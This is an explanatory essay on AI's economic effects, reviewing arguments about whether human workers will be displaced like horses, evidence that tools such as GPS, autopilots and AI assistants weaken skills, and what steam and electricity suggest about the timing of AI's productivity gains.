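In *What About The Horses?*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) thinks human workers will not lose their place as horses did. Tabarrok uses the economist's definition of perfect substitutes, which replace each other at the same rate in every task. If one AI system can do the work of ten software engineers, it is a perfect substitute for people only if it can also do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. AI is nowhere near this, and even people with and without degrees are far from perfect substitutes for each other. Tabarrok says engines, by contrast, were about a hundred times better than horses at everything.

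That is historically inaccurate, because tractors could plough long before they could weed. The horse in the example isn't a perfect substitute for the tractor either, because the tractor is five times better at ploughing but ten times better at hauling, and the farmer still gets rid of the horse. Tabarrok partly concedes this, saying that imperfect substitution means people will produce more alongside AI, but that wages can still fall if what they produce becomes cheap enough.

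His argument about tools is much better. Food prices fell enormously, but farmers still earn a living because machines let each of them produce far more. Horses couldn't operate the machines, so each horse's output stayed the same while prices fell. People can learn to use new machines and invent new jobs for themselves, which is a large part of why Leontief's forecast failed.

But this protects people only while the machine needs a person to operate it. If an AI agent can run the accounting software as well as the bookkeeper can, better software raises the agent's output too. An employer must then decide whether to buy equipment for a person or for an agent. For now, agents are still weak at judgment and unreliable on long tasks, so the person often adds a lot.

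Tabarrok also points out that people own the AI systems and will spend the proceeds, partly on things that people make. When farms mechanised, people spent most of the extra income on goods and services that horses couldn't provide. Search engines made office workers far more productive, but people spend little of the gain on search engines and much more on restaurants and health care.

He says his argument could fail if robots become about as capable as people and replace many workers, but remain too expensive to make society much richer. It could also fail if people spend most of their time and money in virtual worlds, on status goods that only AI can make.

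### Will people still pay for people?

In *You are not a horse* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht develops the argument about spending. He argues against Leontief using Leontief's own method, tracing each purchase back through its supply chain. A cup of coffee, for example, takes the labour of a barista, a roaster, a lorry driver and a farmer. Demand for human labour would disappear only if every stage of every supply chain stopped using human workers.

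Albrecht asks where customers will spend the money they save when AI makes something cheaper. Power looms reduced the labour needed for a yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that textile employment rose for decades before demand levelled off. As goods became cheaper, Americans shifted their spending to services, which now make up about two-thirds of consumer spending. Workers receive a larger share of each dollar spent on services than on goods. Albrecht cites research that attributes over three-quarters of such shifts in spending to rising incomes rather than changing prices, so he expects people to keep buying services provided by other people as they get richer.

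He then supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy entirely. If human labour still accounts for at least 30% of the value of the rest, such as elder care, surgery and live performance, then workers receive at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

or 4.5% of all income. Albrecht adds that a falling share doesn't mean falling demand for labour if the economy grows quickly enough.

If workers receive 60% of income today and their share falls to 4.5%, output must grow to about 13 times its current size (0.60 ÷ 0.045) to keep their total income the same. That would take about 88 years at 3% growth a year, or 27 years at 10%. If their share fell to 4.5% sooner than that, workers would be poorer until output caught up.

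The 4.5% is also a floor only if his assumptions hold. If just 5% of spending went to these human services, labour's share would be 1.5% and output would have to grow fortyfold. Albrecht also makes his opponents' position very hard to defend, because he defines the horse outcome as zero demand for human labour. Even horses don't meet that definition, since people still pay to ride them and watch them race.

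Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), thinks that labour's share will probably fall towards zero, but he first explains how it could rise. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the amount of machine-made goods they have and L is the amount of human-made goods. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods only one. But K can keep growing, while there is only so much human labour. Eventually the person has so many machine-made goods that another is worth almost nothing, and would rather have a ticket to a concert.

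If L stays at 1, workers' share of income under the formula is about 15% when K is 2.5, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. So even a mild preference for human work could make that work extremely valuable, provided that machines keep making more of the same things.

Trammell doubts that human work will become more valuable just because AI makes other goods plentiful. Original Coke's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as companies invented hundreds of other drinks. If 7Up had been the only alternative, people would have tired of it as it became plentiful, and Coke would have grown more valuable. Similarly, an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their income on songs. But later generations invented cars and telephones, and AI could invent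 new goods much faster.

Services provided by people also take time to enjoy, so they compete with other ways of spending that time. If the alternatives become good enough, people may not want to go to a concert even if it is free. Some passengers already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver.

Trammell's argument reveals a weakness in Albrecht's evidence. When richer people bought more services in the past, only humans could provide most of them, so we can't tell from the figures whether customers wanted a human or just the service. Albrecht describes one experiment that separates the two. When buyers knew that others couldn't have the same artwork, its value to them rose by 44% if a person had made it and by 21% if AI had. This supports Albrecht, but the result may not apply to services such as processing insurance claims, where few customers care who does the work.

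Trammell admits that a strong preference for people may survive, as it has in chess, where audiences still spend more to watch people than computers. He also thinks wages may well rise; his argument is about labour's share of income. But he says that a share stuck below 5% would have much the same consequences for inequality and influence as a share of zero. Albrecht's floor is 4.5%, so even if Albrecht is right, Trammell's main worry would largely remain.

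### Who owns the machines?

Trammell and Restrepo both expect most income to go to the owners of machines. This would be harmless for people who own enough machines. Leontief gave the example of a prosperous farm family in Iowa. Around 1930 they worked 75 or 80 hours a week with horses and simple tools, and most of their income was in effect wages. Fifty years later, machines did most of the work. The family's labour was worth no more than before, but they lived much better because they owned the machines.

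Leontief called the mechanization of American farming almost painless. Conversable Economist objects that he was describing only the families who stayed in farming. Agriculture employed between 25% and 30% of American workers in the early 1930s, but only 2 or 3% by 1982. Roughly nine in ten had left farming, and they didn't receive a share of the machinery owned by the families who stayed.

This is also a problem for Tabarrok's claim that people will own the AI systems. Some people will, but a bookkeeper who rents her home and has no savings owns no part of a data centre, just as a horse owned no part of a tractor. She is better off than the horse only if she can find other work or if the government gives her some of the income from AI. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the income from it. Leontief's remark about voting applies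 here only if voters still have enough power to insist on such a policy.

### What the employment figures of 2026 can and cannot settle

The evidence so far partly supports both sides. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But their study's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

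Albrecht offers some evidence for optimism. The American industries that buy the most software pay workers 67% of the value they add, compared with 55% in those that buy the least. The government also projects that employment of software developers will grow by 17.9% between 2024 and 2034. But the difference in workers' share may arise only because industries full of office workers buy a lot of software, and Albrecht himself says the projections could be completely wrong.

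Experiments on single tasks don't settle the question either. Autor describes one by Noy and Zhang (2023), in which 453 professionals did writing tasks. Those with access to ChatGPT took 17 minutes on average instead of 27, and their work received higher marks. A third of them said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer without editing it. An employer could conclude that writers are now more valuable, or that it needs fewer of them. Autor calls current conclusions about AI and job losses controversial.

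The gap among young workers is worrying because the decline in horses also showed first among the young. If employers are replacing junior staff with AI while keeping experienced people, total employment could look healthy for years. But employers may also be hiring fewer young people because interest rates are high or because they overhired earlier. Young people who can't find office jobs can also look for other work, whereas the drop in young horses came from fewer births.

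Total employment can also mislead because, as Leontief warned in 1983, it combines workers displaced by machines with workers hired to meet growing demand for services. A steady total could mean that little is happening, or that both changes are large and cancel out. Researchers would have to follow workers from one job to the next to tell which.

Even perfect figures for 2026 would describe AI that still needs people for much of its work. A statistician in 1900 could have correctly reported that steam had not displaced the horse, but that report would have been a poor guide to 1925.

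Driverless taxis may be a better test, because they do nearly all of a driver's job. If fares fall and many passengers still pay extra for a human driver, Albrecht's view will look stronger. Trammell expects that in the long run almost nobody will pay extra for one.

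## Do tools weaken the skills of those who rely on them, and is AI different?

A worker who keeps a job may still forget how to do it without a machine. The worry that tools weaken skills goes back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC. In it, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents writing and offers it to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who can look things up will stop practising their memory, and that people who have read a lot without a teacher will seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that a written text can't answer questions and only repeats the same words.

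The usual reply to Thamus is that writing did weaken memory, but the loss hardly mattered because people gained science, law and history. The reply also points out that we know about his complaint only because Plato wrote it down. This is probably true, but nobody measured people's memory before and after they learned to write. In the 1930s Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers in Yugoslavia, many of them illiterate, who could perform songs thousands of lines long. Even these singers built each performance out of stock phrases and scenes rather than reciting it from memory.

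The reply also includes gains to a whole society over centuries, which don't help a pilot whose autopilot has just switched off. Newer tools allow a better test, because researchers can measure what users can do without the tools.

### Calculators and satellite navigation

When pocket calculators reached schools in the 1970s, many parents and teachers feared that children would never learn arithmetic. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 research reports and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally became better at pencil-and-paper arithmetic. In fourth grade, however, at age nine or ten, sustained use seemed to harm basic skills.

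Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies of calculator use in 2003. Students who used calculators in lessons and tests improved at calculation and problem solving. When students took the tests without calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no harm to either skill.

Much of this is probably because teachers kept teaching pencil methods, so students still practised them. A calculator also does only the arithmetic. A student who wants to know how much carpet a room needs still has to realise she should multiply its length by its width. It is harder to explain why fourth grade was the exception, since younger children were also learning to calculate. And the studies don't show what happens to adults who haven't done long division for twenty years.

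Satellite navigation takes away more of the practice, because a driver who follows spoken directions never has to choose a turn. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used satellite navigation over their lives, then had them navigate virtual places without it. The heavier users had worse spatial memory. Thirteen of the drivers came back three years later, and spatial memory had declined more in those who had used satellite navigation more since the first test.

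*How is GPS used?* lists other studies with similar findings. In them, people who depend more on satellite navigation rate their sense of direction lower, feel more anxious about finding their way and are worse at learning the layout of new places. Lack of practice may have weakened their abilities, but people who get lost easily also have a good reason to use satellite navigation.

Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule out the possibility that poor navigators were more likely to become heavy GPS users. They report that the heavy users' reliance on GPS didn't come from feeling that they had a poor sense of direction. This is weak evidence, because people can misjudge their sense of direction. Only 13 drivers were retested and nobody was assigned at random, so the study makes a loss of skill plausible but doesn't establish it.

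### What pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots are a better test of whether people lose a skill they once had, because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising computers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working airline pilots, who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation.

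The pilots' physical skills had lasted well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows how to steer) turned off. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they strayed from their assigned altitude only 10% of the time, compared with 2% under full automation. The difference was not statistically significant.

Casner and colleagues then took away the computer that tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along the route. Nearly all the pilots remembered how to tune the old radio beacons, but only one finished the flight without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the published minimum altitude.

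The pilots had even more trouble with faulty instruments, after the experimenters had secretly disabled the warnings. When the altimeter was wrong, all 16 remarked on a problem, but 12 followed the faulty reading more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 slowed down until the stall warning went off. Pilots who had practised such failures in their regular training did no better than those who hadn't.

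The study had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, so it can't show how much skill these pilots had lost. But the pattern matches that of a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. They kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures, picture the aircraft's position and recognise faults.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Pilots who follow what the computer is doing may therefore keep their skills better, but the study had only 16 pilots, and the weaker ones may simply have been more easily distracted. The skills that faded were keeping track of a situation and working out what has gone wrong. This is worrying for office work because these skills make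 up much of what lawyers, programmers and managers do.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't automate. The operator's main jobs are then to watch the machine and to take over when it fails.

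Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An operator who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. He also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone called to an emergency has no time for that. He usually has to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, so he needs more skill than he did when he ran the plant every day.

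Watching is also difficult, because even a highly motivated person can't keep looking for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the event instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings doesn't guarantee their attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The operator also can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to make decisions faster and more accurately than he can.

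Bainbridge's main remedy is practice, either through a short period of manual control on each shift or in a simulator. She knew of one automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there. She mentions this to show how much skill matters to workers, but switching also gave the operators the practice they would need in an emergency.

Simulators can't prepare operators for faults that nobody has imagined, so she wanted training to cover general strategies as well. The most reliable systems may require the most training, because their operators get so little experience of trouble in normal work. She also noticed that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators wouldn't have that experience.

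*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) looked at three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Doctors who already had the skill

Deskilling can mean losing an ability or never acquiring it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses the word only for the loss, and argues that loss is easier to detect and fix. A doctor who has lost a skill can be compared with her own earlier results, but a doctor who never learned it has no better results in her past.

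The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had introduced AI. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after.

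*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The fall remained after allowing for other measured differences. The Hospitalist reports that every doctor in the study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the researchers saw the fall as "a genuine change in behavior".

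*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections to the study. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor will find, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths also didn't fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become worse.

The speed of the fall is another reason for doubt, since doctors with that much experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the software to point one out, and so looked less carefully when it was off. Careful looking is probably easier to recover than a lost skill, but a missed adenoma harms the patient either way.

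A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it.

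The seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from before to after. AI helped these doctors while they used it but didn't make them better or worse at working alone.

This is better evidence than the Polish study because the researchers planned it in advance and compared each doctor's own results over a longer period. But it doesn't rule out some loss of skill, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after they stopped using AI, too few to say much about them individually.

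### Learners who never acquire it

Experiments with learners have more consistent results, and most suggest that AI harms learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, gave GPT-4 to students at a Turkish high school for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with only their books and notes, but 17% lower in an exam without AI. Another group had a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers. They scored 127% higher than the book group in practice and about the same in the exam.

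The students also misjudged their own learning. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. This is close to Thamus's complaint about readers who seem wise but aren't.

Programmers who used AI while learning a new tool had similar trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 people who already knew Python two tasks with a library they had never used, a set of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

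The gap was largest on debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. People without AI had made more errors during the tasks and fixed them themselves, which is probably how they learned. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users by how they had worked. The four who had AI write everything scored 39% on average, while the seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65% and took less than three minutes longer. These groups are very small, and because people chose their own way of working, the better learners may have been more likely to ask only about concepts.

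*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone solved 12 fraction problems, and some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held the answers. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone. The other two experiments repeated this with improved controls and with reading comprehension.

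The table gives the average scores without AI at the end of each experiment. The last column is Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two groups by the typical spread of scores within each group. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Experiment | People analysed | Had used AI | Never had AI | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 |
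| Liu and colleagues, fractions with better controls | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | 52 | 50% | 67% | 0.74 |

The gap of 17 percentage points in Liu and colleagues' first experiment is probably too large. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak students from the group without AI but kept those in the AI group who had copied the AI's answers. They fixed this in the second experiment by testing students beforehand, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

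People who had used AI also skipped more problems once it was taken away, although in the second experiment this difference could have been due to chance. Liu and colleagues think AI makes people expect quick answers, so that working alone feels harder. They may be right, but 15 minutes is too short for people to forget how to do fractions. Participants were paid the same whatever they scored, and some may have been annoyed at losing the assistant. The experiments are clearer evidence of missed practice and lower effort than of damage to an ability.

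How people used AI mattered here too. In the second experiment, those who said they had mostly asked for answers scored 65% afterwards, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that in earlier research, assistants that withhold answers could similarly prevent a loss of skill but had not yet left people more skilled than those who learned without AI.

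People also find answers hard to resist. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for more help when asking cost them less, and those who asked did worse after the help was gone. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot on one recruitment website, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter still did. Schools and employers that rely on asking people not to use AI can expect similar results.

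The study that got the most attention is among the weakest. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and 15 of 18 couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each other group.

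Critics pointed out that the groups were small, that only 18 people returned for the final session, in which the researchers swapped who had ChatGPT, and that the team had publicised the work before peer review. A simpler objection is that lower effort and trouble quoting the essays don't show that people's brains had got worse at writing. People naturally put in less effort when software does the writing, and can't easily quote sentences they didn't compose.

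Nearly all these experiments tested people within an hour or so of using AI. Liu and colleagues cite one exception, a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework still did worse some time later. However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI detection did better colonoscopies afterwards than those trained without it. The study compared only six doctors, but software that points out polyps could plausibly teach beginners where to look, while they still have to handle the camera and decide what each polyp is.

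### Reliance as part of being human

Some philosophers think the question of what people can do without their tools is flawed. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up. They count the notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically and put the information there himself.

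On this view, testing Otto without his notebook is like testing Inga after removing part of her brain. Clark applied the idea to AI in a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*, "Extending Minds with Generative AI". He argues that people have always used outside tools to think, and that AI can improve human thinking as well as replace it. After a computer program beat the best human players of the board game Go, for example, people began to make better and more original moves. He also says people will need to learn when to trust these systems.

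An AI model doesn't meet the conditions that made Otto's notebook part of his mind. Otto wrote the notebook, so in trusting it he trusts his own earlier judgement. A language model gives him answers he has never considered, and trusting them automatically would be a mistake. The company that runs the model can also change it overnight.

Dependence on AI could still be harmful even if AI became part of people's minds. Clark and Chalmers say that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If a company closed Otto's account, he would lose part of his memory.

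Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025) argue in *Science* that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others have learned. Nobody can work out all of medicine or engineering alone, so relying on other people's knowledge is ordinary. They expect AI, like the earlier technologies, to need new rules and institutions.

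This explains well why using AI isn't a sign of weakness, and why "without any help" is an odd standard for human ability. But a library leaves more of the work to its users than a language model does. A student who borrows three books on the French Revolution still has to compare them, decide which to believe and write the essay. A language model can do all of that. It can also answer questions, which Socrates complained that writing couldn't do. A reader who gets a fluent answer to every question may find it even harder to notice what she hasn't understood.

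### Why AI is not a calculator

People often point to calculators to argue that fears about AI will eventually look silly, and the classroom studies give this some support. But calculators did little harm because they did one narrow part of the work, schools kept teaching the skill, and their answers were almost always right. The argument works for AI only where the same is true.

AI does much more of the work than earlier tools did. The student with the carpet problem can photograph the question and get the answer without deciding what to multiply. A manager can ask for a letter refusing a customer's claim and get both the reasons and the wording from the software. Schools and employers could still make people practise, as schools did with arithmetic, but the practice would have to cover writing, planning and judgement as well as one set of exercises.

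AI also makes mistakes that are harder to notice. A person who presses the wrong key on a calculator usually gets an absurd number, which a rough estimate is enough to catch. GPT-4 got only about half of the Turkish students' problems right. Newer models are far better at mathematics, but they still make mistakes of judgement, and they present them in confident, well-written prose. To catch these mistakes, people need the skill they have been leaving to AI. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, AI users fell furthest behind on debugging, which programmers need in order to check AI's code.

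Agents also differ from calculators in that they keep working without further input, for example while the user is in a meeting. The user is then in the position of Bainbridge's operator, and lacks the feel for the agent that a handler gets for a dog by working alongside it.

Office workers have more time to check their work than pilots and plant operators do. A contract can wait until tomorrow, and a programmer can test new code before anyone depends on it. This helps only if employers leave people time to check, which they may not do, since saving time is usually the reason for using the agent.

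The risk is probably greatest when AI is reliable enough for people to stop practising but still fails occasionally, because they then have to catch its failures with little practice. If an agent fails half the time, its user will keep doing much of the work and stay in practice. If it became as dependable as a calculator, most people could safely forget the skill, except in an outage, when many of them would need it at once.

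Many of the people now checking AI's work learned their trade before AI existed, like the former manual operators in Bainbridge's early automated plants. The people who would succeed them are the young workers whose employment has fallen behind in the jobs most exposed to AI. Those who are hired may learn less if AI does the simple tasks that used to train beginners, and those who aren't hired won't learn the job. A firm can avoid the problem for a while by recruiting experienced people from its rivals, but if the rivals have also stopped training beginners, there will be fewer experienced people to recruit each year.

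## What do earlier general-purpose technologies suggest about the benefits of AI and their timing?

People rarely regret losing an old skill if the technology that replaced it made them much richer. Hardly anyone today can shoe a horse or work a handloom. Economists mostly look at steam, electricity and computers to judge whether AI will bring similar gains, and how soon.

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed the idea of general-purpose technologies in a 1995 paper, "General Purpose Technologies: Engines of Growth?" They gave three criteria: industries across most of the economy use the technology, it keeps improving for a long time, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that use it.

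AI probably meets the first criterion, at least potentially. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks done by about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks done by 19%. But this is an estimate of what AI could do, and an engineer in 1890 could have made an equally broad one for the electric motor.

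AI meets the second criterion most easily. METR's time horizon for AI agents has been doubling every few months, and prices have fallen just as steeply. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, faster than any price fell in the history of steam or electricity.

The third criterion is the most important for growth. Cheap electric power led inventors to design refrigerators, washing machines and better lifts. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) points out in *AI and the Economy* that the greatest gains came in the industries that used electricity, not in the one that sold it. There is still little evidence that AI has a similar effect. Esposito and Zhang cite two working papers which find that people have started 10 to 20% more firms in the industries where AI helps founders most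 or can do more of the work. But a new firm may only sell a cheaper version of an existing product rather than something new.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought this third feature could also cause delay. A manufacturer won't design an electric washing machine until many homes have electricity, and a power company won't wire those homes until people have something to plug in. Each side's investment partly benefits the other, which doesn't pay for it, so both tend to invest too little and too late. AI companies don't seem to be waiting for their customers. Private US investment in AI rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025. Any delay is more likely to come from the firms that use AI.

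### The factory and the dynamo

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later, in "The Dynamo and the Computer", the economic historian Paul David offered an explanation by comparing computers with electricity, which had also been slow to raise measured productivity.

A typical factory of the 1880s ran on one large steam engine. The engine turned shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. All the shafts had to turn even if only one machine was working. Owners built factories several storeys high and packed the machines close together, because long shafts wasted power.

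Many factory owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. According to Buteau's summary of David's argument, *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, this swap brought almost no measurable gain in productivity. The large gains came when engineers gave every machine its own small motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could be light, single-storey buildings. Managers could arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them, and workers could stop one machine for repairs without stopping the rest.

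This took about forty years. Thomas Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery, and they did not reach half until around 1919. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and David calculated that the spread of electric motors accounted for roughly half of the acceleration.

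Factory owners had good reasons to wait. An owner whose old building was still sound gained little by pulling it down, much as a farmer with healthy horses could put off buying a tractor. Electricity from power stations was expensive until the stations grew. Few architects or managers had yet learned how to plan a factory without shafts.

Not all of these causes apply to AI. A law firm doesn't have to demolish its offices to use a language model, and it already has computers and an internet connection. But lack of know-how is at least as serious a problem as it was in 1900. The firm has to work out which documents AI can draft, who will check them, how to train beginners who no longer do the drafting, and what to charge when ten hours of work takes two. If it bills by the hour, it may not want to finish sooner. The economist Brad DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, compares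 adding a chatbot to a customer support page with installing the dynamo and leaving the factory as it was.

The electricity analogy therefore supports expecting a delay in AI's benefits, but not one of forty years. Much of that time was spent replacing buildings and constructing a power network, and AI's users can skip most of that work. The history of factories is a much weaker guide to how long it takes to reorganise an office.

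### How much steam added to growth

Steam took even longer than electricity to deliver its benefits. The historian Nicholas Crafts measured its effect in "Steam as a General Purpose Technology" (2004) using growth accounting, which in its simplest form multiplies the saving to a technology's users by their share of the economy. If steam makes an industry 10% more efficient and that industry produces 5% of national output, national output rises by 0.5%.

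Crafts estimated that steam added only 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker between 1760 and 1830. It added about 0.2 points a year over the next two decades and about 0.4 between 1850 and 1870. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, so the largest effect came about a century later.

Early steam engines burned so much coal that they were worth using mainly at mines and in places where coal was cheap. Many mills kept their water wheels, and as late as 1830 British industry got about as much power from water as from steam. Few businesses could use a steam engine profitably in 1800, so it could fascinate visitors and still have almost no effect on national income. After 1850, high-pressure engines used far less coal, and railways and steamships spread the benefits beyond the factory.

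Computers took less time to raise growth than earlier technologies did. American productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor, compared with delays of about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. Crafts noted that computers had already done more for growth than steam did at its peak. Three cases are too few to extrapolate from, but they are no reason to assume that AI must take as long as electricity did.

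These precedents also don't guarantee that a boom will last. Paul Krugman, another economist, thinks electrification is a good precedent but that two others deserve equal weight. The computer boom faded disappointingly early, in the 2000s, and the great rise in productivity after the Second World War didn't come from radical new technologies.

A technology may also raise growth only while it is spreading. Once every home has electric light, there are no more gains from installing it. The boost to growth lasts only if the technology keeps improving or helps people invent other things, which is why the third criterion matters so much. Even then, AI might only replace the fading contribution of earlier computing, leaving growth near its old rate.

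Economists who apply such methods to AI reach very different estimates. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably take over a little under 5% of all tasks within ten years and save about 14% of their cost. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about two-thirds of 1% over the decade. The same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assumed that AI would follow the pattern of electricity and computers, and estimated that it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth each year, or roughly 8 to 14% over a decade.

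Acemoglu based his estimate on what AI could do before 2024. Agents can now do many tasks that he left out, so his estimate looks too low. But Aghion and Bunel assume in their comparison that AI is as important as electricity, which is the point in dispute.

A more cautious article published by the IMF (2025) argues that railways and computers raised hopes and fears as extreme as those about AI, and that history should make people wary of both extremes.

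### How productivity can fall before it rises

In "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described another reason why gains appear late. To use a new technology well, a firm has to retrain staff, clean up its records and redesign its procedures. This work is an investment, like a new building, because it pays off for years. But national statistics mostly treat it as an ordinary cost, so they include the wages but leave out what the work produced.

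Suppose an insurance company has 100 employees who each produce services worth $100,000 a year. It buys an AI system and assigns ten employees to spend two years reorganising how it handles claims. In the third year those ten return to serving customers, and each of the 100 employees now produces 10% more. The last column shows what the statistics would be if they included the redesign, valued at what the ten employees would otherwise have produced.

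| Year | Serving customers | Redesigning the work | Measured output | Change in measured output per employee | Change if the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | $10 million | – | – |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9 million | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9 million | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $11 million | +22% | +10% |

Measured productivity drops in the first year, although everyone is doing useful work. In the third year it jumps by 22%, which overstates the gain, since the company is only 10% more productive than at the start. The company also gave up $2 million of output to get that 10%. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like the letter J.

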